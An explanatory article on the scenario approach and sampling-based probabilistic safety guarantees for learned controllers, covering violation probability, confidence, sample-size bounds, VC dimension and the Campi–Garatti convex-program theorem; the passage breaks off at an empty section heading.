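# The scenario approach and sampling-based guarantees for learned controllers

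## What a sampled safety guarantee says

The scenario approach is a method for making decisions under uncertainty from a finite random sample of situations. Its theory bounds how often such a decision will fail in situations outside the sample. The approach emerged in the mid-2000s from control engineering, the discipline that designs the rules machines use to regulate their own behavior. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) ask, roughly, what the probability is that a design based on a finite set of observations will still be appropriate in situations nobody has observed. This is the central question of the scenario approach.

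Engineers can rarely prove that a controller learned from data, especially a neural network, is safe in all circumstances. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, call that task intractable in general for a nonlinear system under uncertainty. Engineers can usually run the controller many times, in a simulator or on the real machine, and record what happens. A sampled safety guarantee is a statement about future runs based on such a record, and its exact meaning is easy to get wrong.

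### A drone in the wind

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) describes a real drone that flies through gates only slightly wider than itself in strong wind, using a controller with a representation learned from flight data. A simpler, simulated drone from *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) is enough to illustrate the definitions. It has to reach a goal region within 64 time steps and avoid several unsafe zones despite gusts. Its state has six components (position and velocity in three dimensions), and three forces steer it. The controller in the paper is not a neural network, but the paper's definitions allow any kind of controller, so we assume here that a neural network computes the forces.

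The network is then the controller, also called the policy: a rule that turns the states observed so far into the next control input. The disturbance is whatever acts on the system without the controller choosing it, which here means the gusts. With x for the state, u for the control input and w for the disturbance, the flight unfolds step by step:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where uₜ = π(x₀, …, xₜ).

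Here f is the physics of the drone and π is the controller. The two together, each reacting to the other, form the closed loop. A small steering error at step 10 changes the state that the network receives at step 11, and that state may be unlike anything in its training data. High accuracy on single inputs therefore does not settle whether the flight is safe. One has to look at a whole trajectory, a closed-loop run or rollout. (Open-loop control is the alternative in which the designer fixes the list of inputs in advance and the wind cannot alter it.)

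A safety requirement classifies each run as acceptable or failed. The drone's run is acceptable if it reaches the goal in time and never enters an unsafe zone. A number g can represent the result, with g ≤ 0 for an acceptable run and g > 0 for a failure. Karg and colleagues, whose neural network steers a kite that tows a boat, consider, for example, setting g to the largest value that any constraint function reaches at any step, so violating one constraint at one step is enough to fail the run.

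A scenario, written δ, is one sampled instance of everything uncertain that a run depends on. For the drone, it consists of the starting state and the full sequence of 64 gusts. For the kite, it also includes the initial error in the state estimate and the measurement noise. The controller and δ together determine the run. Each flight is one scenario, so 200 recorded flights give N = 200, even though they contain 12,800 gusts. Gusts within a flight can depend on one another to any degree, as long as the flights are independent.

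"Scenario" also has another meaning in control, which can be confusing. Karg and colleagues design their kite controller with a "scenario tree", a small set of disturbance values for the planner to branch over. Those values are not drawn at random, so no probability bound follows from them.

### Every disturbance, or all but a few

Let θ stand for the decision, here the weights of the network. Campi and Calafiore, in *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, set out two demands that one can make of it. The robust demand is

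g(θ, δ) ≤ 0 for every δ in Δ,

where Δ is the set of all scenarios that can occur. The chance-constrained demand is

P{δ : g(θ, δ) > 0} ≤ ε,

where P is a probability distribution over the scenarios. The requirement must then hold with probability at least 1 − ε, and a small share of scenarios may violate it.

The robust demand needs no probabilities, but it depends entirely on Δ. If Δ contains gusts that the motors cannot counter, no controller meets the demand, and the engineer has to shrink Δ and accept a guarantee that covers only the smaller set. The chance constraint can still be met if such gusts are rare enough. Campi and Calafiore describe ε as a tuning knob. Lowering ε brings the problem closer to the robust one, while raising it leaves room for better performance in the scenarios that the decision handles.

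Both problems are very hard to solve exactly. The robust problem usually has infinitely many constraints. The chance-constrained problem is hard even before optimization, because computing the failure probability of a single controller means evaluating an integral over all the uncertain quantities. If each of the 64 gusts has three components, the integral is over 192 variables, and sampling avoids having to evaluate it.

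Campi and Calafiore also point out that P sometimes describes how often different scenarios actually occur, and sometimes only the relative importance the engineer gives them. If the engineer invented the gust distribution, a 1% failure probability under it does not predict one crash per hundred flights.

### Two probabilities, one inside the other

The violation probability of a decision is

V(θ) = P{δ : g(θ, δ) > 0},

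the probability that θ fails its requirement on a new scenario. Some authors call it the risk. The violation level ε is the threshold below which somebody claims that V lies. V is a fact about the controller, the requirement and the wind, and normally nobody knows it. The engineer can write down ε.

The claim "V is at most ε" rests on N randomly drawn scenarios, and a random draw can mislead. All the recorded flights may happen to fall on calm days. The confidence parameter β is the probability, over the draw of the N scenarios, that the claim is false. The complete guarantee reads

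Pᴺ{V(θ) ≤ ε} ≥ 1 − β,

where Pᴺ is the probability of drawing a particular set of N independent scenarios. There are two probabilities here, because V is itself one. To picture the inner one, hold the controller still and let the wind vary over all future flights: at most a share ε of them fail. For the outer one, imagine repeating the whole project, with new recorded flights each time and a new controller designed from them. In at most a share β of these repetitions does the claim about future flights turn out false.

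Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*, carried out this repetition on a toy medical problem. The decision was a band that predicts the severity of a disease from a simple inspection, and the rule was to take the narrowest band around a straight line that contained all of 100 sampled patients. V was the probability that a new patient falls outside the band. They had invented the patient population, so they could compute V exactly. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 data sets. V varied but never went above 0.11, and an exact calculation showed that it would do so with probability 7.73 × 10⁻⁴. Saying that V is below 11% with confidence 1 − 7.73 × 10⁻⁴ therefore means that, for all but a fraction 7.73 × 10⁻⁴ of data sets, fewer than 11% of new patients would fall outside the band.

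They then swapped in a different population that fitted the straight line much better. The band became far narrower, but the distribution of V stayed exactly the same. The distribution is unchanged only in problems like this one, but the theory's bounds hold in general, whatever P is. The literature calls such a guarantee distribution-free, meaning that it assumes P exists but doesn't require the engineer to know it. A wrong guess about the population worsens performance (the first band contained a lot of empty space) but doesn't invalidate the claim about V.

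A distribution-free guarantee still assumes that the scenarios are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one distribution, and that future cases come from the same distribution. If the scenarios are flights recorded in April winds, for example, the guarantee applies only to flights in those conditions.

Campi and Calafiore suggest that β can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, because the required number of scenarios grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. β cannot be zero, since an unlucky sample remains possible however large N is. Reducing ε takes much more data. A typical guarantee therefore pairs a modest ε with a tiny β, and this pairing causes much of the confusion about what such guarantees mean.

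### What the statement does not mean

With ε = 0.02 and β = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee allows V to be as high as 0.02, or about 20 failures in 1,000 flights. The value 1 − β = 99.9999% is the confidence that V is within this limit, not the probability that a flight is safe. For a controller designed from the sample, the probability that the data were misleading, so that V exceeds 0.02, is at most β. If the data were not misleading, the next flight fails with probability at most ε. The overall chance that the next flight fails is therefore at most ε + β = 0.020001, almost all of it from ε. This bound applies to one flight of 64 steps. If V is 0.02, a drone that makes 50 independent flights has about a 64% chance of failing at least once.

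The drone may still be unsafe in some cases even if no sampled run failed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports on a neural network trained to steer a zeppelin around obstacles in a wind field with uniformly random turbulence. Empirical evaluation missed the network's unsafe behaviour, but exhaustive verification took 4.1 hours to find 72 regions with concrete counterexamples. The failures needed specific sequences of turbulence that uniform random draws almost never generate. Such a network could satisfy a chance constraint with a small ε and still fail the robust requirement. The guarantee would be correct for the turbulence distribution that was sampled, but it would not help against an adversary, or a real wind, that produces those sequences more often.

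The remaining confusion is between the failure rate in the sample and V itself. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tests a quadrotor with a neural safety filter, a component meant to keep it away from obstacles. There were no collisions in 288 runs, and the paper reports a 95% upper bound of 1.04% on the collision probability. It acknowledges that this figure treats the runs as independent, although they took place on only 24 maps, with 12 starting points on each. Each safety or performance requirement has its own V, and the zero applies only to collisions. In one of the two configurations tested, the same 288 runs included one that entered the safety margin around an obstacle and about nine that never reached the goal.

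### Was the decision chosen before or after the samples?

Zero failures in 288 runs is decent evidence of safety if the controller was already final when the runs began, but it can be very weak evidence otherwise. *Convexified Open-Loop Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Non-Gaussian Systems* (2020) gives the example of a quadrotor in a crosswind that must satisfy its constraints with probability at least 0.9. One method in the comparison, particle-based control, plans against a batch of sampled disturbances. The method calculated that its plan satisfied the constraints with probability 1, but fresh simulations gave 0.767. The optimizer had selected the plan because it worked on the sampled winds, so its success on those winds was weak evidence about any others.

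If the engineer freezes the network before drawing the scenarios, each run fails independently with the same probability V. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) stress that bounds of this kind depend only on the number of runs and the chosen error rate, not on the robot's complexity. Here V is fixed and the bound that the engineer computes from the runs is random, so β is the probability that the computed bound is wrong.

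A common practice falls between these cases. Engineers train several controllers, test them all and keep the one that did best, so they choose after the test from candidates that existed before it. Suppose that 100 candidates all have V = 0.05 and that each flies its own 50 test runs. Each candidate has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of completing its runs without a failure, so around eight will have a perfect record, and the engineer will pick one of those. Vincent and colleagues show that the guarantee needs a correction for the number of candidates and note that some earlier work left it out.

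Data are fresh if nobody consulted them during the design, regardless of when they were collected, so a data set from last year can still be fresh. If an engineer ran simulations this morning, watched two runs crash, retrained the network and then replayed the same random winds until everything passed, those simulations are not fresh.

Freezing a controller and then testing it is much cleaner than certifying it on the data that shaped it, but it requires separate test data, which can be hard to obtain. As Paccagnan and colleagues describe, the designer cannot learn from scenarios kept back for testing, but moving them into training loosens the bound. This scarcely matters with a fast simulator, but it matters a lot when each scenario is a real flight or a patient who has undergone an invasive test. The scenario approach aims to use the same data for both design and certification, with a guarantee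 that weakens the more the decision could adapt to the sample. When Campi and colleagues replaced the straight line in the medical example with a curve that has one more adjustable parameter, the probability that V exceeds 0.11 rose from 7.73 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻³.

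## Testing a controller that was fixed before the samples were drawn

Control engineers worked out the mathematics of testing a fixed controller in the 1990s, before the scenario approach existed. They developed it for robustness analysis, the study of whether a given controller still works when the machine's mass, stiffness or drag differs from the design model. In the classical method, the engineer gives each uncertain parameter a range and tries to prove that the controller works for every combination of values in those ranges.

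Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the problem. *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems* (Vidyasagar and Blondel, 2001) lists several. In one of them, the engineer knows only a lower and an upper limit for each entry of a square matrix A and must determine whether every matrix within those limits is stable, so that the system ẋ = Ax settles down instead of diverging. A single matrix is easy to check, because it is stable exactly when all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. But a grid with ten values for each of the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix already has 10¹⁶ points, and checking them all would still miss the matrices between them.

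Stengel and Ryan (1991), in *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems*, drew the parameters at random instead. They computed the eigenvalues for each draw and estimated the probability of instability, with a confidence interval. Ray and Stengel, in *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness*, applied the technique to a controller for a flexible robot arm. Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, made the link to NP-hardness by showing that the computation becomes manageable if a high-confidence conclusion is accepted in place of a worst-case guarantee. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, gave explicit sample sizes that are much smaller than the classical ones.

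Sampling replaces the requirement that every matrix in the box be stable with a chance constraint, so it does not solve the NP-hard problem. Vidyasagar and Blondel point out that one unstable sample proves that the box contains an unstable matrix, but the box may still contain one even if every sample is stable.

### No failures in N runs

Suppose that the frozen controller θ is worse than claimed, so V(θ) > ε. Each run then succeeds with probability 1 − V(θ), which is less than 1 − ε. The runs are independent, so all N succeed with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. If the engineer picks N so that

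(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β,

a controller with V above ε has at most a probability β of getting through without a failure. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure bound:

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵ this is 11.513/0.01005 = 1,145.5, so the engineer needs 1,146 runs. For small ε the formula is close to ln(1/β)/ε. Reducing β from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ therefore only doubles N, while dividing ε by ten multiplies N by about ten.

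The derivation never mentions what a scenario contains, so the answer is 1,146 for four uncertain parameters and for four thousand.

β limits how often a bad controller passes, not how often a controller that passed is bad. An engineer who submits only bad controllers will see very few passes, but every one of them will be wrong. The test is also hard on good controllers. One with V = 0.001, ten times better than required, completes 1,146 runs without a failure only about 32% of the time.

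### Measuring the failure rate

An engineer may want to know V itself, and not just whether it is below some level. The natural estimate is V̂, the share of runs that failed. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality states that V̂ misses V by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²), so

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

runs are enough. With the same two numbers this gives 61,031 runs, about 53 times as many.

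The difference comes from the random scatter of V̂. Its standard deviation is √(V(1 − V)/N), so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The Chernoff–Hoeffding formula also has to hold for every possible V, including V = 0.5, where the scatter is greatest. The zero-failure bound only has to rule out failure rates above ε when no run has failed, and an event with probability ε usually occurs within a few multiples of 1/ε draws. The Chernoff–Hoeffding formula is therefore much looser when no run fails. After 61,031 runs without a failure, it gives V ≤ 0.01, while the zero-failure bound gives V ≤ 0.00019 at the same β.

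### When some runs fail

If k of the N runs fail, the exact condition for claiming V ≤ ε is

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability that a controller with V exactly equal to ε fails k times or fewer. Setting k = 0 gives back the zero-failure bound. With k = 1, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, N rises from 1,146 to 1,418.

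Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive a formula that avoids solving the sum numerically:

N ≥ (1/ε) · (k + ln(1/β) + √(2k·ln(1/β))).

The sample-size formula is slightly pessimistic. For k = 10, it gives 3,669 runs, and the good controller with V = 0.001 passes that test 99.8% of the time. Allowing ten failures instead of none therefore takes about three times as many runs but almost removes the risk of rejecting a good controller.

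The engineer can also fix N, count the failures and solve the condition for ε. One failure in 1,146 runs then supports the claim that V is at most about 1.24%. It is not valid to respond to that failure by adding 272 runs to reach 1,418 and applying the k = 1 test as if that had been the plan. The controller has then had two chances to pass, so the probability of a false claim can be as high as 2β.

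### The largest value seen

Often each run produces a number, such as the largest tracking error, and the engineer reports the worst of N runs. Tempo and colleagues showed that the zero-failure sample size also covers this case. After 1,146 runs, the engineer can say with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ that at most 1% of future runs will exceed the largest value in the sample. This claim can be false only if all 1,146 sampled values fall below the level that exactly 1% of all runs exceed, which happens with probability 0.99¹¹⁴⁶.

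The guarantee limits how often future runs exceed the sampled maximum, but not by how much. Suppose a drone's tracking error stays below 1 metre except under a rare combination of gusts, which has probability 0.0005 and throws the drone 50 metres off course. About 56% of test campaigns with 1,146 runs never meet that combination, so they will report a worst case below 1 metre. It is correct that at most 1% of flights exceed the reported value, but the true maximum is at least 50 times larger.

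*Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* gives an example in which the failures have zero volume. The system has four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and the test draws 4,603 parameter combinations, the number required for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01. Every sampled system is stable, though the largest real part of any eigenvalue is only −0.0000042. But whenever the first parameter equals exactly 0.01, the system has an eigenvalue at zero and is not stable, whatever the other three parameters are. Worst-case analysis therefore cannot certify a box around the nominal system that extends to 0.01 in every parameter. The sampled box has more than six million times the volume of that box, and Bai, Tempo and Fu argue that a small risk may be worth taking for such a gain.

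The number of uniform draws needed to find the true maximum grows exponentially with the number of parameters n, whereas the zero-failure bound does not depend on n. To land within 0.01 of the worst point in each parameter, a draw has to hit a box of volume 0.02ⁿ. That takes about six million draws on average for n = 4 and about 10¹⁷ for n = 10.

### Choosing a controller with the samples

All these formulas treat θ as a constant. If the engineer uses the runs to choose θ, then θ depends on the runs, and we can no longer multiply the per-run success probabilities, 1 − V(θ), to conclude that all N runs succeed with probability (1 − V(θ))ᴺ.

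In an extreme case, a drone controller could be a lookup table. It stores the starting position of every recorded flight, together with a list of forces that would have brought the drone safely through the gusts of that flight. From any other starting position, it switches off the motors. This controller passes every recorded flight, whether there are 1,146 or a billion, but an exact starting position practically never recurs, so V = 1.

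To extend the zero-failure bound to a finite list of n candidates, replace β with β/n. Each candidate with V above ε passes all N runs with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one such candidate passes is less than n(1 − ε)ᴺ. The adjusted bound therefore covers every candidate at once, and the engineer may use any criterion to choose among those that passed. The required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of n, so 100 candidates need 1,604 runs instead of 1,146, and a million need 2,521.

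The list of candidates must be fixed before the test scenarios are drawn. Alamo and colleagues did this in an experiment that fitted an upper and a lower curve around an uncertain signal. They built 400 candidate pairs of curves from one sample, then chose among them using 1,981 fresh scenarios, for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. When tested on ten times as many new scenarios, the chosen pair failed 5 times, a rate of about 0.00025, well below the guaranteed limit of 0.01.

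Controllers with continuously adjustable gains form an infinite family, so the bound n(1 − ε)ᴺ is useless for them. The first general solution, from statistical learning theory, was to count the different patterns of success and failure the family can produce rather than the controllers themselves. A family shatters a set of scenarios if, for every subset, it contains a controller that fails on exactly the scenarios in that subset. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension ξ is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

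In one infinite family of drones, design θ survives every gust up to strength θ and fails above it. No design fails in a weaker gust and survives a stronger one, so the family cannot shatter any pair of gusts, and its VC dimension ξ is 1. The lookup tables can shatter any set of flights with distinct starting positions, so their VC dimension is infinite and no sample size gives a guarantee that covers all of them.

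If ξ is finite, Vidyasagar and Blondel can guarantee that V̂ is within ε of V for all controllers in the family simultaneously. They also bound ξ for a standard problem, in which a matrix of constant gains has to stabilize a randomly drawn linear system with n states, n inputs and n outputs:

ξ ≤ 2n² · log₂(2e·n²(n + 1)).

For n = 3, there are nine gains and ξ is at most 137. The sample size is then about 600 million for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵.

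Most of that is the price of estimating V on both sides for every controller, good or bad. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) quotes a one-sided result, for controllers that pass every sampled run:

N ≥ (4/ε) · (ξ·log₂(12/ε) + log₂(2/β)).

This brings the nine-gain problem down to about 568,000 runs. As *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019) explains, the result covers any solution that satisfies the sampled constraints. That matters for non-convex problems, where an optimizer is rarely guaranteed to find the best solution.

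Alamo, Tempo and Camacho (2009), in *Randomized Strategies for Probabilistic Solutions of Uncertain Feasibility and Optimization Problems*, used one-sided results to argue that VC-based sample sizes did not always deserve their poor reputation among control engineers. The reputation had some basis, though. *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities* (2013) derives VC bounds for two common classes of control problem but notes that the sample sizes become very large once ε and β are fairly small. ξ may also be infinite or too hard to estimate.

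Simple counting can even do better. If a computer stores each of the nine gains in 32 bits, there are at most 2²⁸⁸ different controllers, and the finite-list bound asks for 21,009 runs. For a neural network with 10,000 weights at the same precision, the count gives about 22 million. (Convex problems allow far smaller samples without any VC dimension, which is where the scenario approach proper begins.)

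### Testing again with fresh samples

An engineer can test one controller at a time, drawing new scenarios for each test, instead of covering a whole family in advance. Alamo and colleagues call this sequential probabilistic validation. In each round, the engineer freezes a controller before running it on a new batch of scenarios. If it fails, the engineer may study the failures and add them to the design data, but the next controller needs a new batch.

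Repeated testing gives bad controllers repeated chances, so the engineer divides β among the rounds. Giving round j the share 6/(π²j²) works, because these shares add up to 1 over infinitely many rounds. If no failures are allowed, the batch size is

Mⱼ = (1/ε) · ln(π²j²/(6β)),

rounded up. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵ that is 1,202 runs in the first round, 1,662 in the tenth and 2,123 in the hundredth. The method of design plays no role in the guarantee, so the candidate can just as well be a neural network.

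Requiring zero failures can make the search go on forever. Alamo and colleagues construct a problem in which the best possible decision has V of about 0.074, below the required ε = 0.1. With β = 10⁻⁴ and a slightly different division among rounds, the first batch has 116 scenarios, and even the best decision passes all of them with a probability of only about 0.00013. Later batches are larger. They prove that, with probability above 0.98, a million rounds produce no accepted decision. To fix this, they let the number of tolerated failures grow from round to round and set the batch sizes with the binomial formula.

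The total number of samples such a search needs depends on chance. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, tested two sequential algorithms on positioning the read/write head in a hard disk drive. They had to measure the sample sizes by repeated simulation because the theory doesn't give the total in advance, and they warn that in the worst case the total can exceed that of a single large design.

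## The scenario theorem for convex programs

The VC bounds need large samples because they cover every controller in a family, including ones that no sensible design method would produce. The scenario approach covers only the controller that solves an optimization problem the engineer builds from the samples. If that problem is convex, the required number of samples depends only on ε, β and the number d of adjustable parameters. Campi and Garatti proved the exact result in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), which sharpened two earlier bounds.

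### The scenario program and its assumptions

The engineer draws N scenarios δ₁, …, δ_N and solves

minimize cᵀθ over θ in Θ, subject to g(θ, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The decision θ is a list of d numbers, c is a fixed vector of objective coefficients, and Θ is the set of decisions the engineer allows. This optimization problem is called the scenario program. Unlike the robust problem, it has only N constraints, so ordinary software can solve it.

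A linear cost can also express worst-case objectives. To minimize the worst value of a cost J(θ, δ), the engineer adds a variable η, minimizes η and requires J(θ, δᵢ) ≤ η for every sampled scenario. This increases d by one. The program can also include several requirements, because g can be the maximum of several functions.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- For each δ, the decisions that satisfy g(θ, δ) ≤ 0 form a closed convex set, and so does Θ. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) The dependence of g on δ can be as irregular as it likes.
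- Every finite collection of scenarios leaves a feasible set with some interior, so there is always a decision that satisfies all the sampled constraints with a little room to spare.
- Every such program has exactly one solution.
- The scenarios are i.i.d.

Uniqueness is a mild assumption, because a fixed rule, such as taking the decision with the smallest Euclidean norm, can break ties between equally good decisions. Assuming feasibility can be more restrictive.

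### At most d scenarios hold the solution in place

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. For example, if the problem is to find the smallest number θ that is at least as large as each of N random numbers, the solution is the largest of them. Only the constraint set by that number is a support constraint, because removing any other does not change the solution.

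Every support constraint is active, meaning that the solution lies on its boundary, but not every active constraint is a support constraint. If two draws produce the same scenario, both copies may be active, but removing either one leaves the solution unchanged, so neither is a support constraint.

A feasible convex program in d variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios it contains. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, prove this by contradiction, as the case d = 2 illustrates. Suppose that the solution θ* had three support constraints, A, B and C. Removing A would then allow a decision with a lower objective value that satisfies every constraint except A, and the same goes for B and C. The line segments from θ* to these three decisions each contain a point with the same objective value, slightly below that of θ*. By convexity, the point on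 the segment to A's decision still satisfies every constraint except possibly A.

The three stopping points have equal objective value, so they lie on one line in the plane, and one of them lies between the other two. Suppose the middle point is the one for constraint A. The other two points both satisfy A, so by convexity the middle point does too. It therefore satisfies every constraint and has a lower objective value than θ*, which is impossible. In d dimensions the same argument takes more steps, starting from d + 1 points in a space of dimension d − 1.

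This limit already gives a bound on the average violation probability. Draw N + 1 scenarios, set one of them aside at random and solve the program with the other N. If the solution violates the one set aside, putting it back changes the solution, so it is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios can be support constraints, and each is equally likely to be the one set aside. Hence

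E[V(θ*)] ≤ d/(N + 1),

where E is the average over data sets.

Calafiore and Campi derived a confidence statement from Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that V exceeds ε by E[V]/ε. The resulting sample size, N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, grows linearly in 1/β rather than logarithmically, so d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵ require about 100 million scenarios.

In one of their examples, a parabola has to pass close to three points whose horizontal positions are uncertain. With d = 4 and ε = β = 0.1, the formula gives N = 399. The largest error over the sampled positions was about 40% smaller than the error a deterministic method could guarantee for all positions. A test on a million new samples gave an estimate of about 0.0042 for V, well below the required 0.1. The bound on the average of V was already 4/400 = 0.01, so most of the excess in sample size came from using Markov's inequality.

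Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, replaced it with a bound that decays exponentially in N:

Pᴺ{V(θ*) > ε} ≤ C(N, d) · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

This result can be read as a bound over a finite list of candidate decisions. Each choice of d scenarios out of N defines one candidate, so the list has C(N, d) entries. The N − d scenarios not used to define a candidate serve as test runs for it.

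### The theorem

Under the four assumptions, Campi and Garatti prove that

Pᴺ{V(θ*) > ε} ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

The two sides are equal if the problem is fully supported, meaning that for every number of scenarios m ≥ d, the program has exactly d support constraints with probability 1. Therefore, no better bound in terms of N, d and ε can hold for all convex problems.

The right-hand side is the same sum that bounds V for a frozen controller that fails k times in N runs, with k = d − 1. Optimizing d variables on N scenarios, with no violations among them, therefore gives the same bound on V as testing a frozen controller N times and seeing it fail d − 1 times. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, one variable requires 1,146 scenarios and two require 1,418, the same as the number of test runs required with zero failures and one failure, respectively.

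Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with N = 1,650 points drawn from an unknown density in the plane. The task is to find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The three variables are the strip's half-width and the slope and height of its middle line, and each point (u, y) contributes the constraint

|y − (slope · u + height)| ≤ half-width.

A new point violates the solution if it falls outside the strip. With ε = 0.01 the sum has three terms:

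0.99¹⁶⁵⁰ · (1 + 16.7 + 138.8) ≈ 6.28 × 10⁻⁸ · 156.5 ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The strip therefore contains at least 99% of the distribution with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. Three points always determine the strip, so the problem is fully supported and the confidence bound holds with equality. The 2006 bound on the probability that the strip contains less than 99% is 48.4, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

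The band around disease severity in the opening section is constructed the same way. With N = 100 and ε = 0.11, the sum gives both probabilities stated there, using d = 3 for the straight line and d = 4 for the curve.

The problem of finding the smallest disk that contains the 1,650 points also has three variables, two for the disk's centre and one for its radius. But sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine the disk alone, so the problem is not fully supported, and 10⁻⁵ is only an upper limit on the probability of a false claim.

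### The proof for fully supported problems

The proof by Campi and Garatti starts by grouping data sets of m scenarios, for any m ≥ d, according to which d scenarios are the support constraints. There are C(m, d) groups, and full support ensures that, with probability one, a data set belongs to exactly one of them. Because the scenarios are i.i.d., renumbering them does not change their joint distribution, so each group has probability 1/C(m, d).

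We now calculate that probability in a different way, for the group in which scenarios 1 to d are the support constraints. Let θ_d be the solution of the program with only these d scenarios. A data set belongs to the group exactly when θ_d satisfies the other m − d scenarios, again ignoring cases of probability zero.

The proof starts with a data set in the group and removes the scenarios after the first d one at a time. The first d remain support constraints throughout, and convexity allows at most d, so none of the others can become one. Each removal therefore leaves the solution unchanged, so the original solution is θ_d, which must satisfy all m scenarios. Conversely, if θ_d satisfies the other scenarios, adding them leaves the solution unchanged, so none of them can be a support constraint. Both directions require each of these smaller programs to have a unique solution.

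Write α for V(θ_d). Given α, the other m − d scenarios all turn out satisfied with probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ, because the draws are independent. But α depends on the first d scenarios and is itself random. If F is its cumulative distribution, averaging over α gives the group's probability, and the two calculations together yield

C(m, d) · ∫₀¹ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

This is a moment problem, because each value of m fixes the average of one power of 1 − α. On a bounded interval, the full list of these averages determines the distribution. F(α) = αᵈ satisfies all the equations, so it is the only solution. Because this argument uses the full list, the assumptions have to hold for every number of scenarios, not just the N the engineer draws.

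The result does not depend on the problem or on P. For example, with three points, a new point falls outside the narrowest strip with an average probability of 3/4, whatever probability density the points are drawn from.

What remains is to return to N scenarios and add up the bad data sets, those with V(θ*) > ε. Within the group 1 to d the solution is θ_d, so a data set is bad if α > ε. Since F has density d·αᵈ⁻¹, the C(N, d) groups together contribute

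C(N, d) · ∫ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ · d·αᵈ⁻¹ dα, with α running from ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this integral into the sum in the theorem, one term at a time.

### Problems with fewer support constraints

The grouping fails when a problem is not fully supported, because some data sets then have fewer than d support constraints. Campi and Garatti fix this by replacing the solution with the largest ball centred on θ* that lies inside all but at most d − 1 of the sampled constraints. The ball violates a new scenario if any point in it does, so its violation probability is at least V(θ*). If the ball has exactly d support constraints with probability 1, nearly the same proof gives the binomial sum for the ball, and that sum is an upper bound on the corresponding probability for θ*.

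Ties can leave even the ball with too few support constraints, for instance when its surface touches two constraints at the same moment. To remove ties, the proof shifts every constraint by a small random vector, a step Campi and Garatti call heating, and then shrinks the shifts to zero. The feasible set needs an interior because otherwise a tiny shift could leave no feasible decision. Because θ* is unique, the solutions of the shifted programs converge to it. A data set that is bad for the original problem is also bad for the shifted one once the shifts are small enough, so the bound also holds for the original problem.

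Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, attaches a random number to each scenario instead of using the ball. When there are too few support constraints, he completes the set with the scenarios that have the largest numbers. His version assumes that, with probability 1, the support constraints alone give the same optimal cost as the full set of constraints. Distributions that can produce the same scenario twice violate this assumption, but he notes that small perturbations often fix this.

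Calafiore also dropped the assumption that every program is feasible, which he considered quite restrictive because it excludes, for example, linear programs with Gaussian uncertainty. Campi and Garatti had remarked, without proof, that the same bound applies when some data sets have no solution, provided one counts only those that do. Calafiore's counterexample shows that this is wrong if programs can be infeasible. It minimizes a single number θ, and each scenario requires, with equal probability, either θ ≥ 1 or −2 ≤ θ ≤ −1.

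Half the time, the two scenarios are of opposite kinds and the program is infeasible. Otherwise they are of the same kind, and the solution violates every scenario of the other kind, so V = 0.5. The probability that a solution exists and has V > 0.4 is therefore 0.5, but the sum for d = 1 and N = 2 is only 0.36. An infeasible program can have d + 1 support constraints, and replacing d by d + 1 in the sum gives a valid bound, which is 0.84 here. Designs that minimize a worst-case cost η and have no other sampled constraints avoid this problem, because a large enough η satisfies any finite set of scenarios.

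### How V is distributed

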